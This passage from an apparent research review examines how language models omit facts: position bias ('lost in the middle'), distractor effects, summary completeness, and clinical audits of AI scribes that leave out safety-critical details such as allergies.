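| Mixtral | 27.5 | 68.7% | 65.4% |

Between 33.3% and 65.4% of each model's book summaries lacked key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23.1% of theirs. Claude 3 Opus did best on both faithfulness and completeness, but among the other models, more faithful summaries were not reliably more complete. Mixtral had the smallest share of faithful claims, yet readers criticised its summaries for omissions less often than those of GPT-4 Turbo. The two models with the longest inputs, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, tended to overemphasise the endings of the books.

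These percentages are probably too low, because readers did not have to list everything that was missing. The cause of the omissions is uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral received each book in pieces of about 2,000 tokens, summarised the pieces and then merged the summaries over many rounds, any of which could drop a fact. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo often received the whole book at once, yet readers criticised GPT-4 Turbo for omissions more often than GPT-4 or Mixtral. All five models date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

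### Whether a summary is supposed to omit

Leaving things out is arguably the purpose of a summary. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600, so even a perfect summary would omit nearly everything. Maynez and colleagues describe summarization as shortening a document "while preserving its information content", which is impossible at this ratio. They also write that a summary should preserve the salient information, which a summary can do.

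The objection is partly valid for the racing benchmark, which counts every listed fact equally. A good explanation of why a driver changed tyres early could leave out the finishing position. The objection is weaker for the book study. Summaries by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo contained almost the same number of claims, but readers criticised 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for omissions, compared with 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Unless each of Claude 3 Opus's claims contained much more information, its summaries had a better selection of claims.

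Importance weighting is the usual answer to the objection, and GAMUT provides the best evidence for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.9 on content that a correct answer must contain and 45.1 on background. It left out unimportant material more often, as a good summariser should, but it also lost more than a third of the available points on essential content, partly because it contradicted facts and failed to recognise the object in the picture.

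Weighting facts does not by itself account for the length of an answer. Under the weighted recall of Jafari and colleagues, a short answer loses points for every listed fact it has no room for, even if the facts it includes are the best possible choice. Limiting the list to the top five facts reduces the problem. The Pyramid method addresses it more directly by comparing a summary with the best possible summary that has the same number of units.

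None of these methods weights facts by the harm that omitting them could cause. In the fire example, only one of the four people mentioned the asbestos, so the Pyramid method gives it the lowest weight. The summary that omits it but reports the destroyed factory and the lack of deaths gets a perfect score, even though people living downwind who read it would not know to close their windows.

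## Facts overlooked because of their position or irrelevant text

A summary of the factory fire can omit the asbestos because the summariser ranks that fact low, but a model can also omit it because of its position or the text around it. The sentence about asbestos may come halfway through a long report, or the sentences around it may discuss the price of new insulation. The fact then has no effect on the output, although the model could use it if it appeared elsewhere or on its own.

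Researchers test for this by keeping the fact and the question the same while moving the fact or adding irrelevant text, called distractors. If accuracy falls, the model has failed to use a fact that it could use before. This is weaker evidence than an observed omission, because most of these tests score the answer to one question and do not measure how often a model would leave the fact out of a summary or a free description. Only the experiments on list recall and on summaries come close to measuring this.

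### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question that someone had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system chose the others as the most relevant passages without the answer, so they looked plausible. Liu and colleagues then moved the right passage to different places in the list. These are the shares of correct answers with 20 passages:

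| Model | No passages | Right passage 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

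GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the position of the right passage. When that passage came tenth, the model did worse than when it had no passages and answered from memory.

The U is much shallower for the other models. The accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct differed by only 4 to 5 points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat-13B's accuracy declined from the start and barely recovered. For Claude and MPT, adding the other 19 passages lowered accuracy more than changing the position of the right one. MPT answered 81.9% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, but at most 56.3% when it received all 20.

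Replacing the plausible passages that lacked the answer with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy, but the models still did worse when the answer was in the middle of the input. Versions of the same models built for longer inputs did no better on inputs short enough for both versions.

In the second task, the model receives 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and must return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. It reached 100% when the question appeared before the pairs as well as after them, probably because the model could then use the question while processing the pairs. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so having the question only at the end does not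 explain the losses there.

Supplying more text therefore has a drawback. In a more realistic version of the first task, the search results did not always contain the answer. Giving the models 50 passages instead of 20 made the answer more likely to be among them, but improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5% and Claude-1.3's by about 1%.

### Proposed causes

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. This attention is usually causal, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The start of a document can therefore influence how the model processes everything that follows. Position encoding, which represents each token's position, can favour the end of the document, because common encodings give more weight to nearby tokens and the end is nearest to the answer. A passage in the middle has neither advantage.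 *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses mathematically how the two mechanisms interact over many layers.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) also attributes position bias to causal attention and position encoding. The other components of a transformer compute the same result for a passage wherever it appears, so only these two can make the order of passages matter. This argument shows where the bias enters the computation, but not how large it is or which position it favours, since both also depend on what the model has learned.

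Liu and colleagues found some experimental support for the role of causal attention. Flan-UL2 has an encoder that reads its input in both directions, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the passage containing the answer, as long as the input fit within the 2,048 tokens used in training. On longer inputs, accuracy was again lower when the passage was in the middle. Reading in both directions is therefore not enough when inputs are longer than those used in training.

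*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes the strongest claim about architecture. In its mathematical model, the middle of the input has less influence on the output even before training, an effect the paper calls structurally inevitable. In its experiment, this dip in influence became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. Those steps are only the very beginning of training, and the paper leaves open whether later training on suitable examples could remove the dip. It also leaves measuring the effect directly in models such as Llama 3 to future work.

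Evidence that training data is a cause comes from experiments that change the data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models that learned the first task recalled almost everything and tended to begin at the start of the list, while models that learned the second recalled items near the end best. GPT-2 trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped recall curve when it had to recall the whole list.

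This last result is directly about omission, because the input list contains every item the model should recall. But the setting is artificial, and the largest of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, recalled almost the whole list even after training on both tasks.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared architectures. They found a preference for the start of the list in a recurrent network, an older design that processes a list strictly in order, but not in T5, which reads its input in both directions. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve for Falcon Mamba 7B, which uses no attention. Causal attention therefore can't be the only source of the effect, and processing text in one direction may be enough to produce it.

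If training helps cause the bias, different training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments at any position within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, missed much less of the information in the middle of its inputs.

Instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, did not explain the U-shaped curve in MPT-30B. Liu and colleagues suspected it because its examples often put the instruction first, but they found the curve both before and after this stage. The gap between the best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4.

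These explanations are compatible. The architecture seems to create a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken, which would also explain why models differ so much. In the Llama 2 family, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter models favoured only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models favoured both ends.

### Needle tests and questions that share no words with the answer

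The most common successor to Liu and colleagues' tasks is the needle-in-a-haystack test. An evaluator inserts a sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model a question about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle usually has nothing to do with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. It also points out that results on such an artificial task are a poor indication of how a model performs in real use.

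*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and placed the needle at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the needle was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with it in the middle than at the start. Accuracy therefore depends on position, but the worst position varies, so "lost in the middle" does not describe every model or input length.

In an ordinary needle test, the question often contains a rare word from the needle, so the model can find the sentence by matching that word without understanding it. *NoLiMa* (2025) removes this shortcut by using questions that share as few words as possible with the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house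 is in Dresden.

Many safety questions depend on a fact that doesn't share the question's key words. For example, if a nurse asks whether a patient can take amoxicillin, the model needs to use a note about a penicillin allergy, even though the word "amoxicillin" isn't in the note.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task, QA-1:

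| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

NoLiMa's scores are low even at 4,000 tokens, partly because its questions require an extra step of inference, so the decline with length is more informative than the scores themselves. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by more than half on NoLiMa but by only about a tenth on QA-1.

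The paper's method adjusts the position encoding according to the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. This supports the view that position encoding contributes to the problem, but even with the method, the score fell by almost half as the input grew.

A correct answer does not prove that the model used the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of Liu and colleagues' questions correctly without any passages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to address this problem, requiring the model to also cite the needle that supports its answer. In one version, a second needle contradicts general knowledge, which should expose a model that relies on memory.

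*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes another recent benchmark, MRCR v2, whose distractors are nearly identical to the target. A long conversation contains the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce the response to one particular occurrence. Finding the right words helps little because they occur in several places.

### Position and neighbouring text in open models of 2025 and 2026

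Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, length and surrounding text together. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of filler text. The filler was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news sites. Each result comes from 50 problems. In each pair of rows below, the second model is a newer release from the same company.

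| Model | 64,000 tokens of worked solutions: end → middle | 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems: end → middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 90% → 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 94% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 94% → 40% |
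| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

With worked solutions as filler, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle of the input as at the end. With unanswered problems as filler, all four lost at least 20 points, even though the input was only an eighth as long. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than their predecessors, though with 50 problems per result, that difference could be chance. The table gives no evidence that new releases have fixed this weakness.

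For most of the models tested, placing the problem in the middle did serious damage only when the surrounding text resembled the problem. With 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. Of the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested with this filler, only Qwen 2.5-7B showed a clear loss, of about 30 points.

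In the five older models, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the correct answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% of the errors on problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many answers are small whole numbers, but the rest suggest that the model solved or copied the wrong problem.

This also limits what we can conclude from the test about overlooked facts. If the input contains dozens of unanswered problems, a model may answer the wrong one without having overlooked the right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call sensitivity to position may be interference from similar questions. Ordinary reports rarely contain dozens of competing questions, although a patient's record may well contain dozens of similar test results.

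Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end, so they were able to solve the problems. Repetition is a limited remedy because someone has to know in advance which fact to repeat. It also worked less well at 64,000 tokens, where two of the four models retested remained 10 to 12 points below their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

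None of the nine models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables in the developers' announcements of the four newest models tested. They found no results from seven well-known families of long-context benchmarks, including needle tests. The tables prominently featured coding and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Position bias may also matter less in practice than in controlled tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a study by Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), who found only a marginal effect in realistic systems that answer from search results. Misleading passages can land in good or bad positions just as relevant ones can, and a bad position weakens the influence of both, so the effects partly cancel out. Average accuracy may therefore change little, but a model could still overlook an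 important fact that is badly placed in a particular document.

### Whether summaries neglect the middle of the source

Summarisation tests omission more directly than question answering does, because no question directs the model to a particular fact. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had models summarise groups of documents and long papers, whose sections they treated as separate documents. They mainly measured faithfulness, a form of precision.

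To measure faithfulness by position, Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence with the document that supported it best and judged it against that document alone. This avoids penalizing a summary for drawing on several documents. If a summary has five sentences and each of five documents fully supports a different one, each document supports only 20% of the summary, even though every sentence is true to its source.

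On four of the six collections, the summaries were usually less faithful to the documents in the middle than to the first and last ones. Position can therefore increase hallucination as well as omission, since a model may still write about a passage it uses poorly and get it wrong.

A second experiment changed the order of the documents, so that the ones most similar to a reference summary came first, in the middle or last. These are the faithfulness scores of GPT-4o's summaries:

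| Collection | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Research abstracts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections, and in the two collections of papers it was the best by a small margin. The largest difference was between the first and last positions in SummHay, whose inputs average about 88,000 words and where GPT-4o strongly favoured the end. In the study by Kim and colleagues, readers of book summaries noticed a similar tendency in Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

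Wan and colleagues also measure coverage by position, reporting how much of each summary each document supports without first matching sentences to documents. Coverage is either U-shaped or higher at the start. They note that Ravaut and colleagues (2024) had found the same patterns by counting the word pairs that summaries shared with their sources.

These coverage results are the most direct evidence here that position affects what a model leaves out of a real text. They don't give a rate of omission because they use no reference set. They show that some documents contribute less to the summary, but not whether the missing material mattered. A scientific paper often states its main findings at the start and end, so a good summary would draw more on those parts. This can't explain the MultiNews results, because the documents there are in random order and an important one is as likely to be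 third as first.

Telling the model to pay special attention to the first, middle or last documents helped somewhat, though least reliably for the middle. Summarising each document separately and merging the results made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than the plain prompt did, and so did updating a running summary one document at a time. The running summary had a different bias, tending to stay with the first document or switch to the last.

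### An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

A model can also overlook a fact in a text of only a few lines. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. By varying the sentence's topic, names and numbers, they produced 58,052 altered problems and used 4,000 of them in most tests.

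In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap that lasts two months and costs $8. How much will she spend on soap in a year? She needs 12 ÷ 2 = 6 bars, which cost 6 × $8 = $48. The altered problem adds that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The answer is still $48, but the model gave three different wrong answers when prompted in three different ways:

- $96, when it reasoned step by step. It calculated 12 × $8, as if each bar lasted one month.
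- $960, when it first divided the problem into smaller questions. It took the 10 months from the sentence about the neighbour, calculated 10 × $8 = $80 and multiplied that by 12.
- $192, when it wrote a short program. It multiplied 12 by 2 instead of dividing, and so bought 24 bars.

Only the second answer uses the irrelevant number. In the first, the model's reasoning repeats the sentence saying that a bar lasts two months, but the model doesn't use that fact. A recall test that looked for the fact in the output would find it, so stating a fact and using it need separate scores.

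The next table gives results for code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. The last column is the share of the 100 original problems that the model solved in every altered version.

| Method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Smaller questions first | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
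| Step by step, majority of 20 answers | 96.0% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Smaller questions first, majority of 20 answers | 99.0% | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a strict standard, because each problem had about 40 altered versions on average and one mistake counts as failure. The fall from 95.0% to 72.4% may also slightly overstate the harm. Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their methods had already solved, so almost any change of wording would probably have lowered the score.

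Step-by-step accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was about an unrelated topic, such as a person's shoe size, but 63.1% when it was on the same topic as the problem. Rewording alone cannot explain this difference. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with similar and unrelated filler.

The model was usually able to solve the altered problems, in that at least one of 20 step-by-step answers was correct for 99.7% of them. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised step-by-step accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. In a mathematics problem, the question determines what is relevant. For a request such as "summarise this report", the model has to decide what is relevant, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant material could lead it to omit more facts.

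### Later studies of distractors

Shi and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, but later studies confirm the effect in newer ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated mathematics problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on one another. This let them add a controlled number of irrelevant quantities and check each step of the solution. Distractors led models to choose the wrong quantities to calculate and to make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors improved results, including on problems unlike those in training.

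Text that is irrelevant to a question can still help a model answer it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured how a preceding sentence changes the score a model gives the correct next word. Irrelevant sentences and random words lowered that score slightly in all but one of the models tested, but a sentence on a related subject sometimes helped. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" if the prompt came after a sentence about the main language of Russia.

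All these experiments use text. Photographs also contain distractors, such as a poster on the warehouse wall or a bright forklift in front of a half-hidden person, but results from arithmetic problems can't show whether such distractors make a vision-language model less likely to mention the person.

Removing irrelevant text before the model reads it works only if the program doing the removing can identify what matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens an input by deleting words it rates as unimportant, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.6% to 51.0% on QA-1 and from 28.5% to 19.7% on NoLiMa. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* warns against a cruder method, cutting out the middle of a long input because models use it poorly. This can delete facts that the model might otherwise have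 found.

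## Omissions of safety-critical facts

The scores described so far don't account for harm, but some medical researchers have had clinicians judge how each missing fact could harm a patient. Much of this work concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign.

### How a clinical audit works

An audit compares a generated note with the consultation or record behind it. A full audit has four steps:

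1. The researchers obtain the source, which may be a recording or transcript of a consultation or the notes from a hospital stay. Actors often play the patients, and several products can then process the same consultation.
2. The system writes its note or summary.
3. Reviewers compare the two. To find hallucinations, they look in the source for support for each statement. To find omissions, they either check the note against a list of key facts or go through the source and mark the relevant facts that the note lacks.
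4. Reviewers grade each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

Many studies of medical summaries do not analyse the risks to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this research, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which did.

### Major and minor errors in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes of mock primary-care consultations. An early version of GPT-4 wrote the notes in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each covering 25 consultations. For each note, two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence, and whether the note included the information in every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change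 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of individual errors. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 3.4 to 1.

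That ratio is uncertain because omissions are counted in transcript sentences and hallucinations in note sentences. The transcripts contain 3.8 sentences for every sentence in the notes, so one missing fact may be counted several times. If each omitted fact took up 3.8 transcript sentences, the 286 major omissions would amount to about 75 facts, slightly fewer than the 84 major hallucinations. The true number of omitted facts is probably between 75 and 286.

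The 3.45% omission rate also understates how much relevant information the notes left out, because the denominator includes greetings, small talk and other sentences that don't belong in a note. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the notes would have omitted about 14% of the relevant ones.

The prompt made a large difference. These are the major errors in three of the experiments, each with 25 notes:

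| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with a template for the note | 4 | 24 |
| 8: revised template and stricter style rules | 1 | 10 |
| 5: model first extracts a list of facts, then writes the note | 25 | 47 |

Both kinds of error fell between Experiments 3 and 8, and both rose in Experiment 5. In another series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0 while total hallucinations went from 4 to 3. These notes therefore don't show the steady trade-off found in many of the image models, although Experiment 8 had slightly more hallucinations than the original prompt, most of them minor. The results may be too optimistic, because the researchers were improving prompts for their own product and compared successive prompts on the same consultations. A prompt with no major omissions there could still produce some elsewhere.

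### Audits in which most errors are omissions

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a trainee doctor read the physician's part, and one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from the conversation. The trainees then checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 44 notes, and 13 notes had none. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other, which also produced a lot of irrelevant or misplaced text. The researchers did not grade the errors by harm.

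Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, checked the model's notes against key facts that two clinical experts listed for each of 14 simulated consultations. ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes from each transcript. The notes averaged 23.6 errors, of which 86.3% were omissions, 10.5% additions and 3.2% incorrect facts. The omitted facts varied between notes on the same consultation. On average, only 53% of the listed facts were correct in all three versions, so a clinician could not learn which facts to check.

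This audit did not include harm grades either, but some of its examples are plainly serious. One note for a pneumonia case left out the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, reused the lists of key facts to test five scribes, four commercial and one free. They played the recorded consultations from a laptop to a phone running each scribe. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free scribe left out 34% of the listed facts on average. The commercial ones left out 13% to 19%, so the best scribe's recall was at most 87%.

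Two clinicians graded the potential harm of each error from 0 to 4, where 4 meant a risk of death. Notes averaged 16.4 errors, 3.0 of which could cause moderate or severe harm. Nine of the 13 most severe errors involved omissions. Two scribes left out the aspirin allergy of a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less than usual. One scribe left out lethargy, a sign of an altered mental state, in a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

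The only error graded 4 combined an omission with a commission error. A patient had pneumonia and sepsis, and the doctor ordered immediate admission and a specific dose of a named antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. It left out the drug's name and dose.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations of AI-generated summaries of hospital records in which omissions were also more common than hallucinations. In one, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 chart summaries. The gap was much smaller in the other, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

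Clinicians also omit more than they misstate. Asgari and colleagues cite a study that found an average of one error and four omissions in clinicians' notes. A high share of omissions in model-written notes may therefore have as much to do with note-taking as with language models.

### A census of three deployed scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Language models did most of the reviewing:

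1. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each proposed error, and the 5,898 that it rated high or medium went forward.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each one, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

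In the end, 618 findings remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Different searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. These duplicates do not affect the share of notes.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 33.5% for wrong statements and 29.3% for additions. Under a written rubric, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The earlier steps had removed many of the less important errors, so this does not mean that most scribe errors are critical.

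The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the same question, and the note stated that the patient was allergic to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might not give the patient aspirin for a heart attack. One scribe often left out the diagnosis. For example, it recorded a clinician's advice for gastroenteritis but not that the clinician suspected gastroenteritis.

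The scribes had no access to patient records, which in some hospitals would supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of findings without knowing which had been kept and which rejected. One agreed with 20 of the 21 kept findings, and the other with all 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected findings in their samples, which the models had rated as important. By these clinicians' standards, 31.3% is probably too low, although people shown a list of suspected errors may tend to agree with it.

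### Why the counts differ

The share of errors that are omissions ranges from 23% to 86% in these audits:

| Audit | Notes | How reviewers looked for omissions | Omissions, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | List of key facts | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | Trainee doctors read the drafts | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | List of key facts | 76.3% |
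| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | Trainee doctors read the drafts | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | One of twelve automated searches | 23.1% |

Some of the difference comes from the scribes. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the same reviewers assessed both products, yet the products' omission shares were 29 points apart.

Error counts also depend on how reviewers search. A list of key facts gives a reviewer dozens of chances to record an omission in each note, but it doesn't include what a model might invent. The trainee doctors, who had no list, found 2.9 errors per note, while reviewers in the two audits that used lists found 16.4 and 23.6. Without a list, a reviewer has to remember the consultation to notice an omission, so the trainees may have overlooked some.

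In the census, by contrast, only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions, while the other ten looked for errors such as invented content, wrong timing and left-right confusion. In a sample of 115 notes that Fox and colleagues examined more closely, omissions made up just 31.1% of the proposed errors before anyone had tried to refute them.

Fox and colleagues used this sample to measure the effect of the review standard. They took the same 1,295 proposed errors and changed either the reviewing model or its instructions. The lenient instructions told the model to keep any error, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

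| Reviewer and instructions | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Omissions, share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore have a failure rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instructions. The "one note in three" figure applies to these scribes under one strict standard for what counts as a failure, and a vendor may quote a lower rate only because it used a stricter standard.

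Under strict review, the panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed errors from the search for invented content across the whole census, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Reviewers could check the transcript to see whether a statement appeared in it, but they had to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the instructions favoured rejection. If the panel had upheld omissions at the higher rate, they would have been the largest class of error in the census.

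The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejections that Fox and colleagues examined. If a penicillin allergy appeared in the account of a past illness but not in the allergy list, the panel would treat it as present, but a doctor who checked only the list would not see it.

Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce the disagreement among published audits, but their experiment supports only part of this claim. Changing the reviewer or the instructions moved the omission share by at most 11.6 points, while the published shares differ by 32 points. No standard brought the census close to 54%. Differences in how the audits searched for errors could account for much of the remaining gap, but the experiment did not vary the search method.

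Audits are easier to compare when they count the same thing. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. In the census, 15.4% of notes contained an omission. The methods differ so much that the similar rates could still be a coincidence.

The contrast is even larger for hospital summaries. The 46 omissions in 147 chart summaries amount to 0.3 per summary. Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians up to ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, and an average of 5.6 per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician. The systems and types of summary also differed, but reviewers given a list of possible omissions don't have to notice each one themselves.

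### Whether omissions are less serious than hallucinations

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. Anderson and colleagues found no clear difference. Omissions made up 76% of all errors and were involved in 69% of the 13 most severe ones, but 13 cases are too few to distinguish those percentages statistically. In the census, the panel rated 26.5% of the proposed omissions as highly important, compared with 34.1% of all proposed errors.

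The choice of reference set probably explains some of this variation. The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues could mark any relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission, including many of little consequence. Anderson and colleagues counted only facts that experts had already selected as important, which excludes most trivial omissions. The average severity of omissions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference set. The number of severe omissions per note is more useful, because adding trivial facts to the reference set doesn't change it.

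Severity grades are also less objective than they look. Anderson and colleagues report 98.1% agreement between their two clinicians, but their scale runs only from 0 to 4, and they counted any two grades within one point of each other as agreement. Grades of 1 and 2 would therefore count as agreement, even though the paper treats 2 as the threshold for moderate harm.

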